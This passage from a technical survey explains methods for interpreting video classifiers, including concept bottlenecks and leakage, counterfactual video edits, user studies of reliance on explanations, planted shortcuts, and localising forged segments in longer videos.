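where A_model is the model's accuracy and A_true is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concepts. Jeyakumar and colleagues trained a classifier on the viewers' own concepts, without any video, and it reached 75.68% on baseball. Taking this as an estimate of A_true, their video model's 68.38% gives a leakage of zero. That doesn't clear the model, because mistakes in detecting the concepts could lower its accuracy by more than leakage raises it.

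A more sensitive test uses only concepts unrelated to the label. If the baseball vocabulary included the colour of the pitcher's shirt, the true colour shouldn't help to tell a foul from a strike. If the predicted score for that concept did help, it would have to contain other information.

Parisini and colleagues also proposed two scores based on information theory. One of them compares a concept's predicted score with its true value, and measures the extra information about the label that only the prediction contains. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on this measure and a probabilistic one scored 0.108. A third design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the concepts determine the label.

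### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention can test whether they do. MoTIF's developers set concepts to zero throughout a video and counted how often the prediction stayed the same:

| Concepts set to zero | Breakfast | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential one | 49.6% | 60.3% |
| The four most influential | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Four random ones | 90.9% | 92.6% |

MoTIF's predictions depend heavily on the scores of a few named concepts, and the explanation identifies which ones. In an ordinary video transformer, removing one concept usually changes very little.

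The developers also tried to correct 30 misclassified videos from each dataset, all with the correct label among the model's top five. Changing up to four concepts by hand corrected 80% of the mistakes on Breakfast and 83% on HMDB51. Changing up to four scores in single windows corrected only 20% and 30%. People can therefore steer the model, but the test did not measure how well they could correct it without knowing the right label.

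A successful repair doesn't prove that a concept's name is accurate either. MoTIF labelled a video of someone applying lipstick as "shaving beard", and setting the concept "barber chair" to zero corrected the label. According to the developers, that concept was active because the person was sitting down. "Seated person" would have been a better name.

Leakage can make a truthful correction harmful. In the baseball example, an engineer who sees a score of 0.91 for a definite swing might correct it to 1, which would change the label from "foul" to "strike". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that interventions can reduce accuracy in leaky models for this reason. Comparing accuracy before and after many truthful corrections is therefore a useful test, and is more demanding than choosing edits that produce the desired label.

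People can also edit the weights, which affects every video. Lee and colleagues tested DANCE on a version of UCF101 with altered backgrounds. For "volleyball spiking", DANCE detected a relevant movement but gave it a weight of zero. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one, increasing overall accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. An engineer would still want to confirm the edit on videos other than those that prompted it.

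### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

*Drop the Details, Get the Gist* cites a 2019 article in which Cynthia Rudin urges researchers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Concept bottlenecks only partly follow this advice. When the second stage is a weighted sum, as in DANCE, a person can verify how the concept scores produced the label, and there is no dispute, as there is with heatmaps, over how to divide credit. But the network that detects the concepts is still as opaque as an ordinary classifier.

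A fixed vocabulary can also omit important evidence. Even with the viewers' own concepts, the classifier mislabeled about a quarter of the baseball clips. On Something-Something V2, a smaller version of MoTIF reached 18.0% with nouns alone, 24.4% with verbs alone and 30.0% with its original vocabulary. When the right concept is missing, the model has to rely on other concepts that happen to occur with it, and the explanation has no entry for "something else". Adding concepts fills some of the gaps but also creates near-duplicates and more room for leakage.

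Some added concepts explain very little because they closely resemble the name of a class. On HMDB51, this was true of MoTIF's top concept in 76.9% of explanations with one encoder and 90.3% with another. In a clip of a film pirate who eats an apple and then throws it away, MoTIF predicted "eat" instead of "throw", and its main evidence was the concept "eat". After the developers removed such concepts and retrained the models, MoTIF remained more accurate than the bottleneck that averages over time on three of the four datasets, so its advantage on those three doesn't depend on them.

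*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage makes a model less interpretable when its vocabulary is incomplete. One of its test models has 22 activations that match named concepts and 500 that don't. Standard measures of interpretability didn't show that leaky models were worse, and experts could still correct the concepts if training had prepared the model for it. This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as tools that people can correct, but a less convincing one of their explanations, because someone who reads the 22 named scores doesn't learn what the other 500 activations contributed.

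Post-hoc methods can explain a classifier already in use, as the two-mask method does for kitchen videos. DANCE's explanations apply only to DANCE, so a company that keeps its ordinary VideoMAE classifier can't use them to check that classifier. An engineer could also combine the two approaches by applying a perturbation method to DANCE's score for "lifting" and seeing whether the score falls when the bench is blurred or the arms stop moving.

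## Edited videos that change the classifier's verdict

Changing a concept score by hand requires a model with named concepts, but anyone can edit a video and rerun any classifier on it. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) start with a video of an object moving down the screen, which their classifier labels "down". Their method, BTTF, generates a new video that begins with the same frame, but the object moves left and the classifier labels it "left". The pair of videos is a counterfactual explanation of why the first label was "down" and not "left".

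### Why a pole vault was not a long jump

*Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues, 2018) presented an earlier version of this idea that used words and boxes instead of new videos. Its system explained why a classifier had labelled a clip "pole vault" and not "long jump" by pairing an attribute, such as "using pole", with a tube, a box that follows part of the picture from frame to frame.

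They froze a trained 3D convolutional network and trained a second module on its internal features. For every label c and attribute s, the module gives each position in the clip a score m(c, s) for the two occurring there together. The score for choosing label A over label B is

y = σ( Σ over the tube [m(A, s) − m(B, s)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose "using pole" scores 0.9 with "pole vault" and 0.2 with "long jump" in each of four frames. The differences add up to 2.8, and y is 0.94. "Running" might score 0.6 with both labels, in which case the differences are zero and y is only 0.5. The system reports the pairs with the highest scores.

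To test the tubes, Kanehira and colleagues masked them and ran the classifier again. Confidence in the predicted label fell in 89% of cases on a set of Olympic sports and 88% on part of UCF101, compared with 76% and 68% for simple baseline boxes. The rejected label was also among the three that gained most in 62% and 64% of cases, compared with 45% for the baselines. (These figures cover the three likeliest rejected labels.)

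The attributes were less accurate. Among boxes that people had drawn, the one that best matched each tube had the same attribute only 13% to 14% of the time, compared with 2% for random attributes. The words also come from the added module, which learned them from human annotations, so "using pole" may describe pole vaults in general more than this classifier's evidence. Masking the pole leaves a hole in the picture, but doesn't show what the classifier would label a long jump.

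### Searching through a video generator

BTTF uses Wan-I2V, a diffusion model that turns a still image into a video. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. Wan-I2V does this in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that shrinks a video to fewer numbers and expands it again. Its denoising steps involve no further randomness, so once the first frame is fixed, the starting noise determines everything that follows. BTTF searches for noise that produces the desired label, without changing the classifier or the generator:

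1. Take the first frame of the original video and some random noise.
2. Adjust the noise so that the generator roughly reproduces the original video. Wang and colleagues call this inversion.
3. Generate a video from the noise, run the classifier on it and calculate a loss.
4. Trace the loss back through the classifier and the generator to find out how each number in the noise should change, and adjust it slightly.
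5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a hundred times with one denoising step, a hundred times with two, and so on up to fifteen.

This makes 1,500 adjustments in the main search. Starting with a single denoising step helps because gradients tend to fade as they pass back through a long chain of calculations. The loss has two terms:

L = −log p(target label) + λ × (style difference)

The first term is 4.6 when the classifier's confidence in the target label is 0.01, and 0.02 when it is 0.98. The second, the style term, keeps the look of the original. For each frame, it compares two small tables of how strongly the red, green and blue values occur together. The tables don't record position, so an object can move without a penalty. But scrambling all the pixels would also leave the tables unchanged, so the style term can only preserve colours. Recognisable shapes and smooth movement have to come from the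 generator, which learned them from real videos.

Inversion keeps the edit small. When Wang and colleagues edited a video to change the classifier's verdict from "salute" to "cheer", the full method made the actor raise both arms on the spot, while the version without inversion made the actor step to the right first. The classifier's confidence was 98% for both edits, so it could not be used to detect the unnecessary step.

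However, the search for the moving object used no inversion. Only the first frame and colours link the video labelled "left" to the original. For human actions, Wang and colleagues chose the number of inversion rounds by hand, from 0 to 40, and used fewer when the two actions were very different. The size of the edit therefore depends on their settings as well as on the classifier.

### Measuring an edit

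The flip rate is the share of edited videos that receive the target label. Two other measures compare each edited frame with the original. SSIM compares the frames' brightness, contrast and structure, while LPIPS compares the features that an image network extracts from them. Identical frames have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

Realism is harder to measure. FID compares the image features of two whole collections, using the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each:

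FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature with means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the distance is (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. FVD applies the same formula to features from a video network, so it can also reflect unnatural movement. Lower values are better for both.

Wang and colleagues tested BTTF on three versions of Video Swin Transformer, trained to recognise directions, facial emotions and human actions. They reported scores for the first two. They compared BTTF with PGD, an adversarial attack that changes the pixels in small steps, and with forms of classifier guidance, a common method for photographs that shifts the unfinished picture towards the target label after each denoising step.

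| | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotions** | | | | | |
| PGD attack | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| BTTF | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 19.03 | 275.44 |
| **Directions** | | | | | |
| Guidance, frame by frame | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 160.48 | 2,072.14 |
| Guidance, from a half-noised video | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 145.22 | 1,796.21 |
| Guidance, from pure noise | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 68.01 | 682.23 |
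| BTTF | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 27.49 | 250.11 |

BTTF's advantage on directions is realism, since two of the guidance methods flipped slightly more labels and stayed about as close to the originals. The scores are consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument that a half-noised video keeps its coarse structure, so later steps can change textures but not an object's path.

On emotions, the attack beat BTTF on all five measures, even though its edits look like faint noise and explain nothing. SSIM and LPIPS scores are better when the changes are small. Wang and colleagues calculated FVD, where lower is better, between the edited videos and the originals, so barely edited videos score close to zero. They conclude that there is still no fair measure.

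### Invisible changes

Changes too small to see can alter a classifier's verdict. Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of 600,000 pixel values, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.001 and lowering every other pixel by the same amount raises the score by 600,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 6, which can easily change the label. Deep networks are more complicated, but many have the same weakness. The emotion classifier was right on 98.9% of ordinary videos and on none of the attacked ones.

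An adversarial change is faithful in the narrow sense that the classifier responded to it, but it fails as an explanation because a person can't describe it or recognise it in another video. A meaningful edit must change something a person can name, such as the direction of a movement, and that change must be what flipped the label.

Searching in a compressed space doesn't guarantee meaningful edits. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a study of photographs, found that following the classifier's gradient in an autoencoder's space produced only imperceptible changes, while adding a diffusion model made the edits more meaningful. Other researchers have steered the search with a second classifier trained to resist attacks. The edits usually look better, but they may reflect the features that the second classifier relies on. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations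 with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids a second classifier for photographs by using an attribution method to choose the region to edit.

BTTF has no second classifier either. Wang and colleagues also gave the generator the same neutral prompt every time, such as "This is a synthetic video", so that the generator couldn't illustrate the name of the target label. To check whether the edits were meaningful, they subtracted the original frames from the edited ones. The differences showed a plausible action or expression for BTTF but scattered noise for the attack.

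This check is not enough, because an edited video can contain both kinds of change. BTTF might turn an angry face into a sad one and also add a faint pattern that causes most of the change in the classifier's output. The visible expression would dominate the difference map, and a viewer would attribute the new label to it. Slightly blurring or recompressing the edited video would help to test for this, since either should weaken a faint pattern more than a facial expression. Filming an actor performing the edited expression would be better still. Wang and colleagues report neither test.

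### How much comes from the generator

Even with a neutral prompt, the generator's training still influences the edited video. For directions and human actions, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the classifier's training videos. A generator trained on thousands of objects moving in four directions will tend to produce one of those four movements, whatever cue the classifier uses. The classifier might detect "left" from the object's final position instead of its motion, but the edited video would look the same whichever cue it used.

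Planting a shortcut would be a stronger test. An engineer could train a classifier on videos in which a small mark in the corner always indicates the direction, confirm that the classifier relies on the mark, and then run BTTF. A faithful method should change the mark. BTTF might have difficulty doing this, because it keeps the first frame and therefore the mark in it. For the same reason, it isn't well suited to finding out whether a classifier uses the pool to recognise swimming.

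*LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) tested the generator's contribution more directly. The method adds noise to the original video and then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to guide each step. It was tested on 7,847 videos of facial expressions, with and without a prompt naming the target emotion, and with and without fine-tuning the generator. The flip rate was 1.00 in all four versions, so the classifier's gradient was evidently enough to change the label. However, this result can't rule out invisible changes, since they would need neither a prompt nor fine-tuning.

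The method then generates the video a second time without the classifier's guidance, and restores the original pixels wherever the two generated versions differ by less than a threshold. This raised SSIM from 0.83 to 0.95 but cut the flip rate from 1.00 to 0.79. In about a fifth of the videos, then, the larger changes weren't enough to produce the target label. The new label must have depended partly on faint differences, or on small losses from compressing the video.

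Those losses can affect a model's output. Varshney and colleagues also edited heart ultrasound videos, and found that merely passing the originals through the autoencoder made the heart model's estimates less accurate. Some of the effect credited to an edit may therefore come from the autoencoder. Comparing the edited video with a reconstructed original, as well as the real one, helps separate the two effects.

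Their method took about 7 seconds per heart video, while BTTF needs about two hours on a high-end processor for four seconds of video. An engineer could run the faster method on thousands of clips, but BTTF is practical only for a few selected cases.

Some methods for making counterfactual videos don't explain a classifier. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses text prompts and feedback from a vision-language model to produce edits that are consistent with cause and effect. Its search doesn't use a classifier, so the results can serve as test videos but don't show what any particular classifier relies on. *TRANSPORTER* (2026) comes closer to explaining a model because it generates videos from a vision-language model's output scores.

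### "Kicking" without a kick

BTTF's most useful result came from the action classifier. When Wang and colleagues used the method to produce videos that the classifier would label "kicking", the videos showed someone stepping backwards and nobody kicking. Many of the kicks in the training videos involved two people, one kicking and the other moving back to dodge, so the researchers concluded that the classifier had mistaken the retreat for the kick.

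This is better evidence than the moving object because no one would expect this edit from the label. The neutral prompt didn't mention kicking, so nothing obvious besides the classifier would have led the generator to produce a backward step. The explanation also led to something a person could check by watching the training videos.

The edited video doesn't show that the classifier ignores actual kicks. It may be easier for the generator to move a standing person backwards than to make them kick, and the search only has to produce one movement that the classifier labels "kicking". The classifier was also unusual. Wang and colleagues had trained it to resist attacks, which tends to make edits more meaningful, and it recognised the action in only 54.2% of ordinary test videos, which covered 60 actions. They could have measured the problem by collecting real videos of people stepping backwards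 and counting how many the classifier labelled "kicking", but they report no such count.

### What one edit proves

If a classifier labels a video "angry" and an edited copy "sad", something in the edit changed its decision. Anyone can verify this by running the classifier on both videos. Finding which change mattered takes more work, because the copy may differ from the original in several ways. An engineer can restore the original eyebrows, mouth and background one at a time and check when the label changes back to "angry".

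Even a precise edit doesn't show that the original decision depended only on the edited feature. Suppose the classifier outputs "angry" only when the eyebrows are lowered and the lips are tight. The smallest edit might raise only the eyebrows, and a viewer wouldn't learn that the lips also mattered. If either feature alone were enough, the edit would have to change both.

Like a heatmap, an edit explains only one video. A flip rate of 0.99 means that a separate search succeeded for nearly every video, and each search may have found a different change. To test how a classifier behaves in general, researchers need to make the same change to many videos. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by playing clips backwards, so that a flower closes instead of blooming or an elephant lowers its trunk instead of raising it. People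 checked each pair for other changes that might give away the answer. Nobody optimises these edits against a classifier, so they can't contain a pattern designed to fool it. But they test only the changes researchers think of, and researchers would probably not have thought to test for a backward step labelled "kicking".

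## What explanations do to the judgement of their users

Deletion tests and edited videos check an explanation against the classifier, but they don't show whether it helps the reader decide whether to believe the label. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested this with a system that answers questions about cooking videos. People given accurate explanations made fewer mistakes than people given only the system's answers, while people given inaccurate explanations made more.

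### A readable layer on top of a neural network

The system answers questions such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" in two stages. First, GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for images, processes each frame separately and outputs a yes or no for each of 28 actions, objects and locations. A probabilistic model then uses the order of the frames to estimate which of these labels are right. If GoogLeNet detects an orange in frames 1, 2 and 4 but not in frame 3, the probabilistic model can infer that the orange was there throughout.

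Nourani and colleagues added the second stage, a probabilistic model, because GoogLeNet's internal features are too complex for a person to read. The model can directly calculate how likely "cut", "orange" and "plate" are in any part of the video. It also reduced the share of wrong labels from 13.9% to 12.0%, but the test frames came from the same 17 videos as the training frames, so both figures would probably be higher on new videos.

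The explanation has three parts. Bars under the video player mark the relevant segments, and clicking a bar jumps to that moment. For the chosen segment, the user sees a score for each action, object and location, and the three most likely combinations of them.

As with a concept bottleneck, none of this explains how the neural network turned pixels into a label such as "orange", so an "accurate" explanation in this experiment is accurate only about the second stage.

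### Accurate, inaccurate and missing explanations

The researchers recruited 160 people online and gave each person one of four versions of the system. The first had only the video player, the second added the system's answers, and the third also showed the real explanations. The fourth showed explanations from other questions, after the researchers had checked that these weren't helpful by accident.

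Each participant answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four videos and saw the right answer after each one. The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right on exactly 16 of them. They analysed the results of about 156 people:

| Comparison | Errors | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate explanations against answers only | Fewer | Shorter |
| Accurate explanations against video player only | Fewer | Shorter |
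| Inaccurate explanations against answers only | More | Shorter |
| Inaccurate explanations against video player only | More | No significant difference |
| Inaccurate against accurate explanations | More | No significant difference |
| Answers only against video player only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The system's answers significantly helped people only when accurate explanations came with them. People given inaccurate explanations did worse than those who had no help. They also agreed with the system least often, although its answers were the same in every version. Nourani and colleagues conclude that these participants relied on the system too little and quickly dismissed correct answers. They also consider the possibility that senseless explanations discouraged people from making an effort.

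To measure understanding, the researchers then asked participants to predict the system's answers to 20 questions about new videos. The three groups that had seen its answers did not differ significantly on this task or in their estimates of the system's accuracy. The researchers suspect that participants had too little time with the system and saw too few of its mistakes.

The accurate explanations may have helped mainly by letting users find the right part of the video. A user who can jump straight to the cutting board can answer the question by looking, without learning anything about the system. This would account for why users answered faster and better but showed no measurable gain in understanding.

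The inaccurate explanations were also unusually easy to distrust. A person who asks about an orange and sees evidence for a different question can tell that something is wrong. The experiment didn't include plausible but unfaithful explanations, which could well persuade people to accept wrong answers.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Trust alone is a poor measure of it. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts of "real" or "fake", 80 of them correct, and a reviewer accepts or reverses each one. An explanation makes the reviewer more willing to accept both kinds:

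| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| All verdicts accepted, out of 100 | 72 | 92 |
| Right final decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 80 |

The reviewer now trusts the classifier more and makes more right decisions, but catches only 4 of its mistakes instead of 12, and is right no more often than someone who accepts every verdict without looking. If accepting a wrong verdict is five times as serious as rejecting a correct one, the weighted error total rises from 8 × 5 + 16 = 56 to 16 × 5 + 4 = 84. Reviewers of long recordings have an even harder task, because they can't watch everything to check the verdicts.

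For yes-or-no questions, an experimenter can calculate both kinds of acceptance from three overall figures:

a = (g − e + p) / 2p

b = (g + e − p) / 2(1 − p)

Here a is the share of correct outputs that people accept, and b is the share of wrong outputs they accept. g is the share of all outputs they accept, e is the share of final decisions that are wrong, and p is the system's accuracy. With the explanation in the example, g is 0.92, e is 0.20 and p is 0.80, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.80.

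In the cooking experiment, inaccurate explanations lowered agreement and raised errors. By these formulas, a must have fallen, which confirms that people rejected more of the correct answers. Accurate explanations raised agreement and lowered errors, so a must have risen, but b depends on the sum of agreement and errors, which could have moved either way. Nourani and colleagues suggest that accurate explanations helped people to recognise the system's mistakes. Their significance tests don't establish this, because none was run separately on correct and wrong answers.

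### First impressions

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) later used a similar system and varied the order in which people met its strengths and weaknesses. Students chose their own searches to find out whether the staff in 30 cooking videos were following kitchen rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Half of the students had explanations.

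Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who encountered the system's strengths first made more mistakes than those who encountered its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated how well it recognised things like carrots. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. The researchers attribute the extra mistakes to over-reliance. This is a reasonable inference from the mistakes and from how much the students said they used the explanations, but the researchers didn't count how many wrong search results each group accepted.

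Explanations had no significant effect on the number of mistakes. When students predicted whether the system would match particular frames to a search, those with explanations were right 59.9% of the time and those without 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. However, the students with explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. Students also rated the segment bars as the most useful part of the explanation, which fits the idea that explanations helped mainly with navigating the video.

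Later work found smaller effects of order. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could control exactly when its mistakes appeared.

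In the first experiment, the order of the mistakes made a clear difference only for wrong boxes on difficult images. Participants' boxes overlapped the wrong ones by an average of 0.19 when most of the mistakes came early, and 0.24 in the other two groups. When participants in the second experiment believed the classifier had been updated, its earlier performance no longer affected how much they agreed with it.

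Pesenti and colleagues also measured agreement with correct and wrong outputs separately, as a test of appropriate reliance should. In the first experiment, agreement averaged 0.80 for correct boxes and 0.18 for wrong ones. Half of the wrong boxes overlapped the right position by 25%, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would have scored 0.125 on the wrong ones, which is close to what the participants scored. However, they could check each box by looking for the face, while the students in the kitchen experiment had to decide which of 30 videos to open. First impressions may matter more when checking takes more work.

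### Trust and preference in recent studies

Many recent user studies measure whether people like or trust explanations. *TraCE*, for example, uses such studies to support a claim about "human-perceived interpretability". These measures are reasonable for comparing ways to present a concept, but they don't show whether users can spot a wrong label.

After trying *LayLens* (2025), a tool that explains why an image might be a deepfake, 80% of the 15 study participants felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. But all ten images each participant examined were manipulated. Someone who called every image fake would have been right every time, so the study couldn't show whether the added confidence was justified. Simplified explanations also seemed clearer and easier to understand than complex ones, but not significantly more accurate.

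Experts can gain too much trust as well. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average confidence was 8.4 in their own scoring, 7.3 in the AI without explanations and 8.8 in the AI with them, so they trusted the explained AI slightly more than themselves. The researchers see strong signs of misplaced trust. One participant described the explanations as "the confirmation for me", which is worrying if they would also have confirmed a mistake.

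Some studies use better measures. *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (2025) compares feedback computed from training videos with ordinary video coaching, and measures how well medical students perform the task. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) asked 195 young adults to judge real and fake videos and state their confidence, so the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy. It also cites earlier experiments in which AI predictions or explanations helped people detect deepfakes. A study of video explanations could use the same design and count separately how many right and wrong verdicts people accept.

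### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

People in the cooking experiments judged individual answers, but an engineer often has to decide whether a model is fit for use at all. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect.

They planted shortcuts in the training data of image classifiers. In one dataset, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty had a hospital tag. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added the cue to images that the model had given other labels, and measured how often it switched to the label associated with the cue:

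S = P(label j with the cue added | some other label without it)

They called a model faulty if S was above 0.85 for any cue, and sound if S was below 0.1 for every cue.

Two hundred people then examined classifiers of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. Participants had either no explanation or one of three kinds: heatmaps from a gradient method called SmoothGrad, scores for named concepts from TCAV (the concept activation vectors that Kim and colleagues developed), or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

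| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had both concept scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues think this raises serious doubt about whether the methods work in practice. The table supports a slightly more favourable reading, because even without a warning, people with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. The warning lowered both of the concept group's ratings by a point, so it seems to have made them stricter rather than better at telling the models apart. However, a rating of 3 wouldn't be low enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

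Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the tag was added to dog photographs, integrated gradients maps for a model that didn't use the tag still closely resembled a map of the tag alone (an SSIM of 0.77 out of 1). A user would see the tag highlighted and wrongly suspect a shortcut. A TV panel highlighted in a soccer heatmap could mislead users in the same way. When the shortcut was background blur, the methods struggled to reveal it even though the researchers knew what to look for. A video classifier's reliance on camera shake or compression might be just as hard to detect, because there is no object to highlight.

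*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The backward step labelled "kicking", which Wang and colleagues found through edited videos, is also a counterexample.

### Starting from a specific suspicion

Explanations are more useful to someone who has a specific hypothesis and a way to test it. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps and concept scores could reveal a visible shortcut when the user knew what it was. They advise choosing an input that contains the suspected cue and computing the explanation for the label the cue is supposed to predict. An engineer who suspects that a soccer model recognises substitutions by the TV panel should look at the heatmap for "substitution" on clips that show the panel, because random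 clips might never include it.

Because of the false alarms, a highlighted panel would still not prove that the model uses the shortcut. The engineer could take 100 clips that have no panel and that the model doesn't label "substitution", paste the panel into each one and run the model again. If 87 of them change to "substitution", S is 0.87 and the shortcut is real. If only 3 change, the panel alone isn't enough to produce the label, even if the heatmap highlights it. This test needs no explanation, but the engineer has to know which cue to paste in, and a heatmap or an edited video can suggest one.

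## Long videos that no one can watch in full

A person can check the explanation of an image classifier's decision at a glance, and the explanation for a ten-second clip in little more than ten seconds. A ten-hour recording at 25 frames a second contains 900,000 frames, and watching it takes longer than a normal working day. An organisation with time to watch all its recordings would have little need for a classifier, so an explanation of a long video is useful only if it first shows the viewer which few minutes to watch.

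| | Photograph | Ten-second clip | Ten-hour recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1 | 250 | 900,000 |
| Time to see everything | A glance | 10 seconds | 10 hours |
| What the viewer needs to know | Where in the picture | Where, and in which frames | Which minutes to open, and whether the rest is safe to skip |

Length also makes some labels much harder to check than others. If a classifier labels a recording as containing a fight, a viewer can confirm the label by watching one highlighted segment. But no single segment can confirm a "no fight" label, because whether it is correct depends on all ten hours.

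Many models also receive only a small sample of the frames. If a model takes 30 evenly spaced frames from a ten-hour video, the frames are 20 minutes apart, and a five-second event has about a 0.4% chance of appearing in the sample. A heatmap can highlight only frames that the model received, so it can't reveal an event that fell between them.

### Finding a forged segment

*Explainable Forensics of Manipulated Segments in Untrimmed Long Videos* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies real videos into which someone has inserted a few AI-generated seconds. The model has to give the start and end of each generated segment and a written reason for flagging it, whereas most detectors label a whole short clip "real" or "fake".

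The TASLE dataset contains 12,472 videos from 11 existing collections, including cooking lessons, factory work, traffic cameras and wildlife. It includes 6,665 generated segments, which last 4.4 seconds on average. A video generator made some of them from the first and last frames of a real segment and a false description of what happened between them. It made others from a single frame and a description, or by replacing or removing one object, such as a car.

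The videos are long only by the standards of this field. They run from 2 to 124 seconds and average about 25, so a person could easily watch any one of them in full. The results measure how well a model finds a brief forgery in about half a minute of footage, and it could perform quite differently on ten hours.

Their system, MSLoc, first searches the whole video cheaply and then examines the suspicious parts more closely:

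1. Cut the video into two-second windows and take eight frames from each.
2. Use a small network to label each window "real", "fake", "real to fake" or "fake to real".
3. Join neighbouring windows that have any label except "real" into a candidate segment.
4. Take 32 frames from the two ends of each candidate and 8 from its middle.
5. Pass these frames to a video-language model, which returns exact times and an explanation.

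The two transition labels help because movement can jump where real and generated footage meet, even if both sides look convincing. On familiar generators, the same network had a detection score of 67.5% with all four labels and 54.9% with only "real" and "fake".

The detection score is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged footage that is forged) and recall R (the share of forged footage that the model flags):

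F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The localisation score measures whether the predicted segments overlap the true ones, averaged over four overlap thresholds (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). If the forgery lasts from second 10 to second 15 and the model predicts 12 to 17, the two segments share 3 seconds and together cover 7, so the overlap (IoU) is 3/7, or about 0.43. This counts as a hit at the two lower thresholds and a miss at the two higher ones. GPT 5.1 rated the explanations from 0 to 5 on how well each matched a reference text.

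| | Familiar generators | New generators | New video collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, first stage only | 67.5% | 62.7% | 47.2% |
| Detection, both stages | 70.1% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Localisation, first stage only | 64.8% | 50.0% | 38.7% |
| Localisation, both stages | 72.2% | 62.8% | 56.3% |
| Explanation score, both stages | 4.05 | 4.04 | 3.88 |

The language model in the second stage helps most on the new video collection, where it raises localisation by almost 18 points. The explanation score hardly reflects how well the system works. Detection is 15 points worse on the new collection than on familiar generators, while the explanations score only 0.17 lower. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took the end frames from the first and last 30% of each candidate instead of the first and last 10%. The explanation score rose from 3.80 to 4.01, although localisation fell slightly,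 from 64.0% to 63.7%.

The reference texts help explain this. A large video-language model wrote them while comparing each generated segment with the original footage, and six people corrected the results. This is a sensible way to avoid invented flaws, but a detector never receives the original. It might flag a segment because of faint pixel traces and then write that a hand moves unnaturally, the kind of phrase common in the references. If the hand did look odd, the explanation would score well even though the detector hadn't used the hand to make its decision.

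### Forgeries missed in the first pass

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage can't recover a segment that the first stage missed. If the first stage finds 80 of 100 forgeries, the reviewer gets at most 80 explanations and no sign of the other 20. Better explanations can't fix this, because the model that writes the explanations never receives the missed segments.

False alarms are a separate problem, and their number grows with the amount of real footage. About 9% of the footage in TASLE is generated. Suppose a test set contains 100 forged seconds and 900 real ones, and a detector flags 70 of the forged seconds and 30 of the real ones. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 70%, and it flags 3.3% of the real footage.

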